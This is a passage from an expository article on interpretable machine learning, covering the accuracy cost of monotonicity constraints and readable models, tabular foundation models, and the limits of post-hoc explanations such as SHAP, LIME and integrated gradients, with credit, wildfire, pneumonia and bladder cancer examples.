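The limit also changes what we can conclude from a small loss of accuracy. Kriuk used 26,681 records of fires in Eurasia, which the model had to sort into controlled burns, uncontrolled burns and wildfires, in order of severity. The constraints applied to temperature, humidity, wind and rain, but not to latitude and longitude, which the model could also use. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and give all three classes equal weight.

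| Features | No constraints | Constraints on weather | Weather deleted | Cost of constraints | Value of weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather and location | 0.832 | 0.784 | 0.703 | 0.047 | 0.129 |
| Weather only | 0.736 | 0.389 | 0.313 | 0.347 | 0.423 |

With location included, the constraints appear to reduce accuracy only slightly. Without it, constraints on the same four features reduce accuracy about seven times as much, and the model is hardly better than one that always predicts the most common class. Location gives the model much of the information it would otherwise get from the weather, so a model with both can satisfy the constraints by relying less on the weather. Someone who saw only the first row could easily think the constraints were true. A lender could make the same mistake with a constraint on savings if its model also used the applicant's average bank balance.

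The loss in accuracy from the constraints also depends on how the developer tests the model. The scores in the table come from random splits of the records. When Kriuk instead tested on 2° by 2° blocks of territory that the model had not seen, the gain from the weather data fell to 0.043 and the loss from the constraints fell to 0.018. With 10° blocks, the gain from the weather data was only 0.005, and the constrained model scored higher than the unconstrained one.

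In theory the best constrained model cannot beat the best unconstrained one, so when a constrained model scores higher, the result shows how far real training can stray from the theory. Kriuk checked 318 comparisons whose order the theory fixes in advance, and the largest reversal was 0.022. Any smaller loss in accuracy, including the 0.018, can't be distinguished from noise. To find out early whether an experiment is worth running, developers can train one unconstrained model with the features to be constrained and another without them. If the two scores differ by less than the noise, no test on those data can measure the accuracy lost to a constraint.

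The same limit applies to the reversed constraints on credit data, which should lower AUC by no more than removing the constrained features would. On Lending Club, the reversed constraints lowered AUC by 9.7%, so removing those features must lower it by roughly that much or more. The correct constraints lowered it by only 0.1%. Other features carrying the same information can't explain so small a loss, so the correct constraints probably fit the data. On the German data, the reversed constraints lowered AUC by 2.5%, which is within the noise, so we can learn very little from the small loss under the correct ones.

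None of these tests covers cases unlike those in the data, where a constraint may be most useful. Kriuk points out that constraints on a weather model seem to reduce accuracy only slightly when the model can use latitude and longitude, but those inputs don't help in a region with no records.

### What fully readable models cost

Rudin's demand for a readable model is a much stronger restriction than monotonicity, and recent studies disagree about its cost.

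*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found almost no loss of accuracy. An explainable boosting machine, the kind of additive model discussed earlier, scored 0.8430, compared with 0.8439 for CatBoost and 0.8440 for TabICL, a large neural network for tables. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference below 0.005 would not matter. The additive model took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

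Laub and colleagues report that their additive network for insurance prices predicted better than the other methods in most of their comparisons. The three-rule list also matched COMPAS in accuracy. However, *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports a lower AUC for an additive model (0.900) than for a black box (0.917). It concludes that a black box with post-hoc explanations did well on its data because the explanations lost little of what the additive model would have shown.

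A basic additive model cannot capture interactions between features. Suppose 1% of patients have a bad reaction if they take neither or only one of two drugs, but 30% do if they take both. An additive model that is right about the first three groups must predict 1% for the fourth. Developers can add a joint term for the two drugs, but this becomes impractical when many features interact at once. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) finds that additive models lose accuracy where such interactions dominate but remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets.

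*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 real data sets. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at predicting a number. No method was consistently ahead at yes/no classification, the kind of problem a lender has. A lender who tries only one readable method may therefore overestimate how much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable model. The study included no black boxes for comparison, so it doesn't show how large that loss is.

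### The new black boxes

The largest comparisons of models for tabular data use chess-style Elo ratings. Each data set counts as a match between every pair of models, and a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss. *TabAbax* (2026) reports ratings on 142 data sets for models that include tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables. These take a lender's past cases as input and predict new ones without further training. The linear and CatBoost ratings below are for the strongest versions, which combine many settings.

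| Model | 98 classification data sets | 44 data sets with a number to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 949 | 793 |
| XGBoost, default settings | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| CatBoost | 1,169 | 1,182 |
| Kumo-Tabular, a foundation model | 1,405 | 1,498 |

On classification, CatBoost should beat the linear model in about 78% of matches. This gap overstates how much less accurate readable models are, because the list includes no additive models, sparse trees or rule lists.

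The foundation models' lead is harder to dismiss. *TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) reports a rating of 1,866 for its model on a different collection of 51 data sets, against 1,404 for the best boosted trees. Switching to the best model for each data set would cut TabPFN-3.5's error by 7.0% and the boosted trees' error by 16.4%, so TabPFN-3.5's error is roughly 10% lower than the boosted trees'. If error means 1 minus AUC, that would raise an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.82.

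These relative figures can exaggerate differences on easy problems. An increase in AUC from 0.997 to 0.998 removes a third of the error, but hardly anyone would notice it. Foundation models can also win often but by tiny margins, as TabICL did in the heart study.

Still, the ratings count against Rudin's 2025 claim that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems. They also suggest that requiring monotonicity can reduce accuracy in a way the credit benchmark didn't measure, since it compared boosted trees only with other boosted trees. A lender that stays with boosted trees because the software can guarantee monotonicity also gives up any accuracy a foundation model would have added.

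Some researchers are trying to make foundation models readable. GAMformer (2024) uses one to draw the curves of an additive model in a single pass, so the lender ends up with an ordinary additive model. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents a model whose prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, with weights the user can see. It matched other foundation models on 55 data sets. A refused applicant could learn which past borrowers led to the refusal, but a neural network still decides which borrowers resemble the applicant.

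### Many good models

Rudin's view that small models usually match large ones on noisy data has a theoretical basis. The statistician Leo Breiman observed in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and called this the Rashomon effect. Breiman also believed that accurate models had to be complex, but Rudin argues that the Rashomon effect undermines this belief.

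Her argument starts with the noise. A flexible model fits some of it and does worse on new cases, so the developer has to use a simpler class of models. Noise also makes more models about equally good. If the set of good models is large, it contains some good model together with every model close to it. Simple functions can usually come close to complicated ones, as a smooth curve can to a slightly wavy one, so one of those nearby models is likely to be simple and, because it is in the set, about as accurate as the best.

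When outcomes are noisy, a simpler model can lose very little accuracy. Suppose half the borrowers have a 10% chance of default and the other half have a 12% chance. A model that predicts these probabilities has an expected Brier score of 0.0978. A simpler one that predicts 11% for everyone scores 0.0979, about 0.1% worse. But if one half never defaulted and the other always did, the simpler model would predict 50% for everyone and score 0.25, while the other model would score 0.

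The argument shows that a simple, accurate model is likely to exist when there is enough noise and simple functions can approximate the complicated ones, but it doesn't show how to find that model. Rudin says the tree-building method that Breiman helped develop in 1984 missed good small trees because it chose one split at a time, whereas programs today can search for the best small tree in seconds or minutes. However, Billa and colleagues found that methods designed to produce small models took significantly longer to train.

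Some credit data may not be noisy enough to allow many good models. One of the data sets used by Jäger and colleagues covers bankruptcies of Polish companies, and the best models there reach an AUC above 0.997. If the features nearly determine which companies go bankrupt, the set of good models may be small. This could partly explain why constraints reduce accuracy so much on this data set.

If the true relationship is monotone or nearly so, a large set of similarly accurate models should include monotone ones. The lender then has no reason, on grounds of accuracy, to prefer a model that penalises people for saving, and can choose among the models on other grounds, such as whether it could defend them to a refused applicant.

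### Images and language

Rudin's argument about noise does not extend to images and language, where large neural networks dominate, so readability there cannot mean a model that fits on a page. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) lists several image networks that gained interpretability without losing accuracy, even on hard benchmarks. In a concept bottleneck, a widely used design, the network first estimates features that people can name, such as the colour of a bird's wings, and then predicts the answer from a weighted sum of them.

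Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs use a similar design for language in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). They drew up a list of more than 33,000 concepts and built a program that labelled over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) with those concepts. Their model, Steerling-8B, has about eight billion parameters. A layer just before the output represents the text as a combination of these concepts and a remainder that they don't cover. The score for each possible word is an exact sum of contributions from the concepts and the remainder. Users can see which concepts favoured a word and strengthen or weaken a concept to change what the model writes.

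Madsen and colleagues measured the loss in accuracy by training models of many sizes with and without the concept layer. The largest used about a thousand times as much computing as the smallest. The layer imposed a small penalty that did not grow with scale. The larger models were also better at predicting concepts and relied more on concepts than on the remainder.

Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. This is less informative than the matched comparison because the gap reflects both the concept layer and the smaller amount of compute. Neither comparison shows that the design would match today's strongest models, which are far more capable.

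Steerling-8B's concept layer explains only the last step of the computation. Most of the network comes before it and determines which concepts apply to a text, and nobody can read that part the way a judge can read a points system. In the last step, a word's score is a weighted sum of concept strengths, as in a linear model, so it is monotone in every concept. Strengthening one concept while the others stay fixed always moves the score in the same direction. MonoNet's learned features have a similar property, but Steerling-8B's concepts also have names from the start.

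## Whether post-hoc explanations describe the model correctly

A lender that chooses a black box for its accuracy needs a separate method to explain refusals, so it matters whether that method describes the model correctly. Rudin argued that explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere, and Rao (2025) proves a formal version of this claim in *The Limits of AI Explainability*. Rao measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest program that reproduces its outputs, and shows that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on some inputs. But an explanation that covers only one region of inputs can be much simpler and still accurate there, so the proof doesn't settle whether methods such as LIME and SHAP describe the model correctly for a particular applicant.

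### Explanations that hide a biased model

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a model's owner can make both methods misleading. They built racist classifiers on real data, including the COMPAS records. The classifiers' predictions for real people were biased, but their LIME and SHAP explanations looked harmless. An auditor who looked only at the explanations could have approved the classifiers.

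This result concerns owners who want to deceive, and it doesn't show that explanations of honestly built models are wrong. It is still a serious problem in lending, where the company that owns the model usually also supplies the explanations. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and tested several combinations of LIME and SHAP, some of which were substantially better at detecting the hidden bias.

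### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the sizes of the scores given to features were not comparable between methods. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the decision. One had seen two explanations of the same loan refusal disagree on whether bankruptcy counted for or against it.

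Krishna and colleagues used these complaints to define measures of disagreement between explanations. The simplest is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. If LIME's top three are income, savings and debt, and SHAP's are income, debt and age, the agreement is two thirds. They compared six methods on four data sets and found frequent disagreement across types of model and data. In an online study, they showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

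Explanations that disagree may both be correct, because the methods may measure different things. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many disagreements to choices that users rarely see, including the reference case with which a method compares the applicant and how it fills in features that it treats as unknown.

Suppose half of a lender's customers have high income and high savings, and the other half have low income and low savings. The model outputs 1 (approve) for customers with high income and 0 (reject) for the rest, ignoring savings. The average output is 0.5, so for an approved applicant SHAP divides the difference, 0.5, between the two features.

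| How SHAP fills in unknown features | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the correlation between them | 0.5 | 0 |
| Using the correlation between them | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When SHAP uses the correlation, we can infer a high income from the applicant's high savings, so savings get half the credit. Both values are correct, but the zero measures whether the model uses savings, while the 0.25 measures how much we can learn about the model's decision from savings. An applicant who receives only the number cannot know which of these it measures. Sarpong and Commey argue that no attribution method is free of such assumptions, and want researchers to report them alongside the results.

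### What a feature's share implies about change

Applicants often want to know what would happen if they changed something. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large group of methods cannot reliably answer this question for flexible models such as neural networks. The proof covers every method with two properties:

- Completeness: the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction for a reference group.
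- Linearity: if the model adds up a separate curve for each feature, each share depends only on that feature's own curve.

SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients. Integrated gradients follows a straight line from a reference input to the applicant, averages the model's slope in each feature along that line, and multiplies each average by the change in that feature.

Suppose three lenders score applicants by savings alone, and compare each applicant with a person who has no savings.

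| Savings | Lender A's score | Lender B's score | Lender C's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 15 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

When a model has only one feature, completeness alone determines that feature's share. For an applicant with savings of 10, the share is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 at every lender. Yet saving another 5 would raise the score at lender A, lower it at lender B and leave it unchanged at lender C. A positive share therefore doesn't mean that increasing the feature would raise the score.

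Bilodeau and colleagues show that such examples exist for any share and any two ways the model might behave near the applicant, provided the models are flexible enough and the reference group includes people outside that neighbourhood. Suppose a rule uses the shares to decide whether the score rises or falls with savings near the applicant. If the rule is guaranteed to be right at least 80% of the time for every rising model, its guaranteed accuracy across falling models can be no higher than 20%. A person who ignored the shares and answered "rising" at random 80% of the time would do just as well.

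This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on the models that people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied typical cases. For a simple family of models of the form axⁿ − x, with a chosen at random, they prove that the sign of the share is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight public data sets, five of tables and three of images. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the feature's share predicted whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment.

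LIME and the model's slope sometimes did much better than SHAP on this question for tabular data, although no method did much better than chance on images. The slope is exact for a small enough change, and SHAP is reliable for linear models. But Bilodeau and colleagues stress that, without strong knowledge of the model, a user can't know in advance which method will work.

Bilodeau and colleagues advise deciding on the question and then running the model repeatedly. A lender that wants to know whether more savings would help an applicant can raise the savings and look at the new score. This takes many more runs when many features change together. They estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to check reliably whether a small change in ten pixels matters, even for a model whose output cannot change abruptly.

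An applicant can use a monotonicity constraint to answer part of the question without running the model. If all three lenders guaranteed that savings never lower the score, none could use lender B's model. The applicant would still not know whether they were dealing with lender A, where more savings help, or lender C, where they don't.

The constraint also makes a Shapley value of zero more meaningful. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of cancer trials that treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that some entry requirements had no effect on the survival results. In general, a value can be near zero because gains and losses cancel. Under a monotonicity constraint, raising savings can never lower the score, so nothing can cancel when SHAP compares an applicant with one reference person who has less savings. A value of exactly zero then means that the difference in savings had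 no effect in any combination of the other features that SHAP averages over.

### How much an explanation rules out

Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation gives a user information about the model's predictions for other people. They start with all the models the user considers possible and keep those that give the applicant the observed prediction. Then they keep only those that also fit the explanation. They call the explanation informative if this second step narrows the possible predictions for a random sample of other people.

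SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth, and even for additive models built from such trees. In an additive model, the SHAP value of savings equals the height of the savings curve at the applicant's value, minus the curve's average. But if the curve can jump anywhere, we cannot infer its height at 10.1 from its height at 10. Günther and colleagues prove that explaining any finite number of predictions does not solve this problem.

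Counterfactual explanations describe a model better if they are exact. Suppose a lender tells a refused applicant that savings of 10 would have been enough. A sufficiently flexible model could approve them at 10 and refuse them at 10.1, so the applicant learns only one more of the model's decisions. If the lender can guarantee that this was the smallest change that works, the applicant also learns that the model refuses everyone who differs from them by less. In practice, most software searches for a close change without proving that it is the closest. Similarly, rules such as "an income of 60 is enough" are informative if they have no exceptions, as with the exact explanations computed by logic, but not if they hold only 95% of the time.

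Günther and colleagues suggest giving people facts about the model along with the explanation, such as a limit on the model's complexity. Telling them that the model is monotone would also help, because one decision of a monotone model determines many others. Even a counterfactual that is not the closest one therefore determines decisions about other people.

### Whether the explanation of a monotone model shows it

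If a model is monotone in income, we might expect the share of its prediction attributed to an applicant's income not to fall when only that income rises. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (Chen, 2023), by one of the two researchers who proposed the pairwise conditions, tests two explanation methods against this requirement.

Baseline Shapley values, the version of SHAP that fills in unknown features from a single reference case, always meet it, for the same reason as the more common version of SHAP discussed earlier. Integrated gradients can fail, as Chen shows with the function

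f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ / (x₁ + x₂),

which rises in both features. The reference is (0, 0), where f counts as 0. Suppose x₁ rises from 1 to 3 while x₂ stays at 1.

| | At (1, 1) | At (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Output f | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Baseline Shapley share of x₁ | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Integrated-gradients share of x₁ | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

If either feature is 0, the output is 0, so neither feature adds anything alone and each has a Shapley value of half the total.

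Integrated gradients uses the slope of f in x₁, which is x₂²/(x₁ + x₂)². On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the two features are always equal, so the slope is 1/4 throughout and x₁'s share is 1 × 1/4 = 0.25. On the line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), x₁ is always three times x₂, so the slope is 1/16 and x₁'s share is 3 × 1/16 = 0.1875. Raising x₁ from 1 to 3 therefore lowers its share, because the slope in x₁ is smaller along the new line. The remaining 0.5625 goes to x₂, which is 1 at both endpoints.

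If x₁ were income, a pay rise could improve an applicant's score but reduce the share credited to income. Chen replies that the shares describe the whole change from the reference, not the latest change, and suggests using the applicant's previous record as the reference. With (1, 1) as the reference, integrated gradients credits x₁ with the full increase of 0.25. In a monotone model, both methods also never give a negative share to a feature above its reference value.

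Baseline Shapley values have a different fault, in how they compare features. Chen's example is a risk score of log(1 + 10x₁ + 9x₂), where x₁ can stand for the number of serious late payments and x₂ for the number of milder ones. An additional serious late payment always adds more risk than an additional milder one, so the model satisfies the strong pairwise condition. Suppose a borrower has four serious late payments and one milder one, and the reference person has none.

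| Method | Share of the four serious | Share of the milder one | Average per serious payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The Shapley values attribute nearly twice as much harm to the milder payment as to each serious one, because the risk levels off as late payments accumulate. In half of the orders, the Shapley calculation adds the milder payment first, when it raises the risk most. The four serious payments always enter together and share the effect of levelling off. Chen proves that integrated gradients always keeps the correct ranking here. He therefore recommends integrated gradients where the strong pairwise condition matters, and baseline Shapley values for models with only ordinary monotonicity. A lender that wants its explanations to reflect both properties cannot rely on either method alone.

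### Whether an explanation can expose a violation

Chen also trained a neural network without constraints on the Give Me Some Credit data and looked at a borrower with five late payments. Adding another payment 30 to 59 days late lowered the predicted risk of default by 0.015, which violates monotonicity. The feature's baseline Shapley share was positive and rose even though the predicted risk fell, so it did not reveal the violation. Its integrated-gradients share fell, but this can also happen in a monotone model.

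A baseline Shapley share that fell as the feature rose would have proved that the model was not monotone, as would a negative share for a feature above its reference value. The integrated gradients results for the same borrower did prove a different fault, because a payment 90 or more days late received a smaller share on average than one 60 to 89 days late, which is impossible under the strong pairwise condition. Chen concludes that explanations can help with debugging but that it is better to start with a monotone model.

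LIME can also miss violations of monotonicity. Freiesleben and colleagues give an example with one feature, x, between 0 and 1, in which the true chance of repayment is x. The model predicts 2x up to x = 0.5 and 2 − 2x above that, so its predictions rise and then fall. The lender approves anyone with a prediction above 0.5. The table shows the slope of LIME's line for three applicants, using three equally weighted inputs for each. The applicant at 0.6 comes from their example, and the other two are added to show what happens nearer the peak.

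| Applicant's x | Inputs tried | Model's predictions | LIME's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 | 0.7, 0.9, 0.9 | +1 |
| 0.5 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.8, 1.0, 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 | −2 |

At 0.6, LIME exposes the violation, and its line fits the model perfectly. But the applicant's true chance of repayment is 0.6, so the lender's decision is correct. Its decisions on everyone within 0.1 of the applicant are also correct, so the violation is no reason to reverse any of them. At 0.45, the slope is positive, although the predictions fall once the feature passes 0.5. At 0.5, LIME gives the feature no weight, although moving it by 0.1 in either direction lowers the prediction by 0.2.

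A LIME slope in the wrong direction proves that the model isn't monotone only if LIME's line fits the model well. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that, when LIME varies the features independently, the line's mean squared error must be smaller than the variance of the feature's own contribution to the line. No monotone model can be that close to a line that slopes the wrong way. If the fit is worse, the model may still be monotone, and the wrong slope may come from the approximation.

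Counterfactual explanations can expose a violation without any such condition. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a deep decision tree on the German credit data, where it was less accurate than a much shallower tree (68% against 73%). The deep tree refused an applicant who asked for a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant for 1,382. If asking for more money should never improve an applicant's chances, these two decisions violate monotonicity. However, a search for the smallest change that reverses a decision will find such a pair only if no smaller change reverses it.

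Freiesleben and colleagues also name two more direct tools. One is the slope of the prediction at the applicant's values. At 0.45 the slope would be +2, so it can miss a nearby fall just as LIME does. The other is an individual conditional expectation curve, which plots one person's prediction as a single feature varies. In the example with x, the curve would rise to a peak at 0.5 and then fall for every applicant.

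Lenders should look at each person's curve separately, because an average can hide the fact that some people's curves fall while others' rise. Even if one person's curve never falls, the model may still violate the constraint for somebody with a different income or debt.

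## What happens when the constraint and the data disagree

A developer who finds a violation has to decide whether the model or the expected direction is wrong. Sometimes the model has only fitted noise. The decision is harder when the data themselves contradict the constraint, and the best-known example comes from medicine.

### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one data set, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate program that produced readable rules had learned the strange rule that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others.

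The rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without that care, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied these patients the care that kept their death rate low.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed the asthma problem, for example by removing the feature, but they could not tell what else the networks had learned. If doctors also treated pregnant women aggressively, a network might have scored them as safe to send home. The team therefore chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the team could see the negative weight and change it.

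Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with a few pairwise interaction terms on 14,199 of these patients. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. Asthma again seemed to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original team had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these two effects have the same cause as the asthma effect.

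The asthma case is some of the best evidence for readable models, because accuracy on the test data could not have revealed the problem. Catching it depended on readers who knew that asthma is dangerous. They might have missed a reversed effect in an obscure laboratory value.

There are several ways to repair such a model. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes how a physician helped edit the same model so that asthma no longer changed the prediction. The paper calls this edit conservative, since one could argue that patients with asthma should get a higher risk than average. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) suggests adding a missing feature that is highly correlated with asthma and retraining the model, which would then probably show that asthma by itself raises the risk.

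The obvious missing feature is the care each patient received. But the hospital hasn't decided on that care when the patient arrives, and the prediction is supposed to help it decide. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) also warns that adding such features may not be enough, partly because some of them lie on the causal path between a patient's condition and the outcome.

### Bladder cancer

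Abbas and colleagues found a similar reversal in a clinical trial, where the data are usually cleaner than in hospital records. The trial enrolled 472 bladder cancer patients at 51 British sites between 2007 and 2012 and checked them on a fixed schedule. Abbas and colleagues excluded 37 patients who had no recurrence but were followed for less than two years. Of the remaining 435, 153 had a recurrence.

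Doctors expect more advanced cancer to return more often. In this trial, it returned in 45.1% of patients at stage Ta (the least advanced), 28.4% at stage T1 and 18.8% at stage Tis (carcinoma in situ). Abbas and colleagues trained boosted trees on 18 features, with and without constraints on seven, and ran the direction test described earlier on 50 cross-validation folds (different divisions of the patients into training and test data). Without constraints, making a feature worse often lowered the predicted risk.

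| Feature made worse | Tests in which risk fell | Largest fall (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma in situ | 90.2% | 20.2 |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | 21.8 |
| Tumour grade | 74.3% | 17.5 |
| Age | 40.0% | 20.4 |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | 6.6 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 11.9 |
| Earlier recurrences per year | 7.6% | 10.8 |

The usual checks did not reveal the reversals. The AUC was 0.718 without constraints and 0.723 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.47). Calibration, which measures whether predicted probabilities match actual rates, looked fine after a standard correction, but the correction did not remove the reversals. Plots of the ten most important features by SHAP value included neither stage nor carcinoma in situ.

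SHAP misses the problem only in plots that show the size of each feature's effect without its direction, though Abbas and colleagues write as if SHAP cannot reveal it at all. When they checked direction, the SHAP value for tumour stage tended to fall as stage rose in the unconstrained model (rank correlation −0.85) and to rise in the constrained one (+0.88). A developer who had plotted the SHAP values against stage would have seen the reversal.

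Logistic regression did little better. Its weight on carcinoma in situ was negative in all 50 folds, its weight on grade in 47, and its weight on stage in 41. An interpretable model can therefore learn the same reversal as a black box, though a doctor can see the reversal by reading the model's weights.

The treatment of sicker patients can't explain the reversals on the number of tumours, because the data on that feature agreed with doctors. The small sample may be part of the reason. By one published standard, a model with 18 features needs 1,454 patients, more than three times as many as the trial provided.

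### Does the constraint repair the model or hide the problem?

The constraints made the model nearly ignore stage, grade and carcinoma in situ rather than learn that a higher stage means a higher risk. It reached the same accuracy mainly with the eleven unconstrained features. We should expect this when the data favor a decreasing effect that the constraint forbids, because the closest permitted fit is usually flat.

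Suppose, in a made-up version of the pneumonia case, that 10% of patients have asthma and the hospital sends all of them to intensive care, where 6% of them die. Of the other patients, who get ordinary care, 11% die. Under ordinary care, 20% of the patients with asthma would have died. A constrained model cannot predict a lower risk for patients with asthma than for the others, so it predicts the overall average of 10.5% for everyone.

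| | Patients with asthma | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the records | 6% | 11% |
| Prediction without the constraint | 6% | 11% |
| Prediction with the constraint | 10.5% | 10.5% |
| Risk under ordinary care | 20% | 11% |

If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, the constraint prevents it from sending home the patients with asthma. If the cutoff is 12%, the hospital sends them home whichever model it uses.

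Abbas and colleagues argue that the constraint corrects the model. If stage looks protective only because of how doctors treated the patients, that effect will disappear in a clinic that treats them differently. A model with no stage effect is then safer than one with a reversed effect, and in this trial it was just as accurate. In the pneumonia example, the constraint reduces the error for patients with asthma from 14 percentage points to 9.5.

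The argument that the constraint hides the problem starts from the remaining 9.5 points of error. This error is not visible in the constrained model, and the direction test will find no violations however misleading the records are. The strange asthma effect first alerted researchers to the influence of treatment, and it helped Caruana and colleagues recognise the same pattern in chest pain and chronic lung disease. If the developers had constrained asthma from the start, its effect would have been flat and they would have had less reason to ask how hospitals treated these patients.

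Both arguments are partly right, and developers can act on both by training a model without constraints first, testing the direction of each feature's effect, and finding out why the model disagrees with the experts before constraining it. Abbas and colleagues similarly recommend testing first and adding constraints where the test finds violations.

Their evidence doesn't settle whether the constraints repaired the bladder cancer model. If the reversal came from treatments that varied between hospitals, removing it should have improved predictions at hospitals the model had not seen. When they tested this by holding out sites, the AUC was 0.721 both with and without constraints. This is a weak test because all the sites took part in the same trial.

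Their explanation is also unproven, as they acknowledge, because the trial did not record treatment intensity separately from the severity of the cancer. They did rule out the possibility that leaving out 37 patients caused the reversal, since it also appears among all 472.

The expected direction may also be out of date. Abbas and colleagues cite research on patients receiving long-term BCG, an immunotherapy for bladder cancer. In these patients, previous recurrences and the number of tumours predict whether the cancer will return, while stage and grade predict whether it will progress and kill. Abbas and colleagues see this as consistent with their explanation, but it also suggests that a higher stage may not mean more recurrences under modern treatment. One of the two risk systems they took their directions from predates that treatment.

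Whether the constraint helps depends on what the hospital uses the prediction for. If it is planning check-ups for patients who will get the usual treatment, a lower predicted risk at stage T1 could be correct, and the constraint would discard useful information. If it is deciding who can go without treatment, the same prediction could be dangerous.

### Rules that hold only for some people

Freiesleben and colleagues' example of very high but volatile incomes shows that a sensible rule can fail at the extremes. In the pneumonia model, a constraint in either direction would be wrong for several features. For instance, risk is low at body temperatures from 36°C to 40°C and higher outside that range.

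Age is a less clear case. In the pneumonia model, risk rises steeply from the late sixties, levels off at about 90 and appears to drop after 100. *GAM Changer* (2021), which presents a tool for editing such models, notes that this contradicts what doctors know. Caruana and colleagues suspect that the drop isn't real, because the data include very few patients over 95. A constraint on age would remove the drop and probably improve the model.

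However, a constraint on age has to hold for every combination of the other features. The pneumonia model also has a joint term for age and cancer. This term adds the most risk for the youngest cancer patients, probably because some of them have had cancer since childhood, and less for people who got cancer later in life. Unless the general rise in risk with age outweighs this effect, risk falls with age among cancer patients. A doctor who says that older patients are at higher risk may be thinking of patients without cancer, but a constraint would apply the rule to cancer patients too.

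The way a hospital records its data can also make a constraint wrong. In these records, a heart rate of 0 means that nobody measured it or that doctors assumed it was normal, and 91% of patients have this value. Any constraint on heart rate would treat these patients, most of whom have healthy hearts, as having the lowest heart rates.

### How a forbidden pattern comes back

A constraint applies only to the features it is set on. When developers of additive models constrained one feature during training, a correlated feature tended to take over the forbidden pattern, as described earlier. The same could happen with asthma. The pneumonia records also include whether a patient was wheezing, which is common in asthma. If a model is not allowed to lower the risk for asthma, it can lower the risk for wheezing instead, and many patients with asthma will still get a prediction that is too low. The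 direction test for asthma won't detect this, because it changes asthma and leaves wheezing the same.

Besides the composite features, Abbas and colleagues left out the number and duration of the first treatment doses, because this treatment is cut short when the cancer returns early. But they kept a feature for whether the patient had received it at all. If doctors gave the treatment more often to sicker patients, the model could still use this feature to recognise some of them and lower their predicted risk.

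Wang and Gupta point out the same problem in fairness, where a harmless-looking feature can be highly correlated with a sensitive one and cause indirect discrimination. They recommend constraining every relevant feature, but this is difficult because many correlated features have no obvious right direction. A more practical check is to compare the average predictions for patients with and without asthma before and after adding the constraint. If the gap hardly changes, other features are probably reproducing the pattern.

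### Monotone but unequal

A monotone score can still favour one group on average. Suppose, in an example adapted from Wang and Gupta, a college scores applicants by their hours of extracurricular activities, giving 0.9 to those with many hours and 0.3 to those with few. An applicant from a poorer school never scores lower than one from a richer school with the same hours. But if 80% of applicants from richer schools have many hours, compared with 40% from poorer schools, the average score is 0.78 for the richer schools and 0.54 for the poorer ones.

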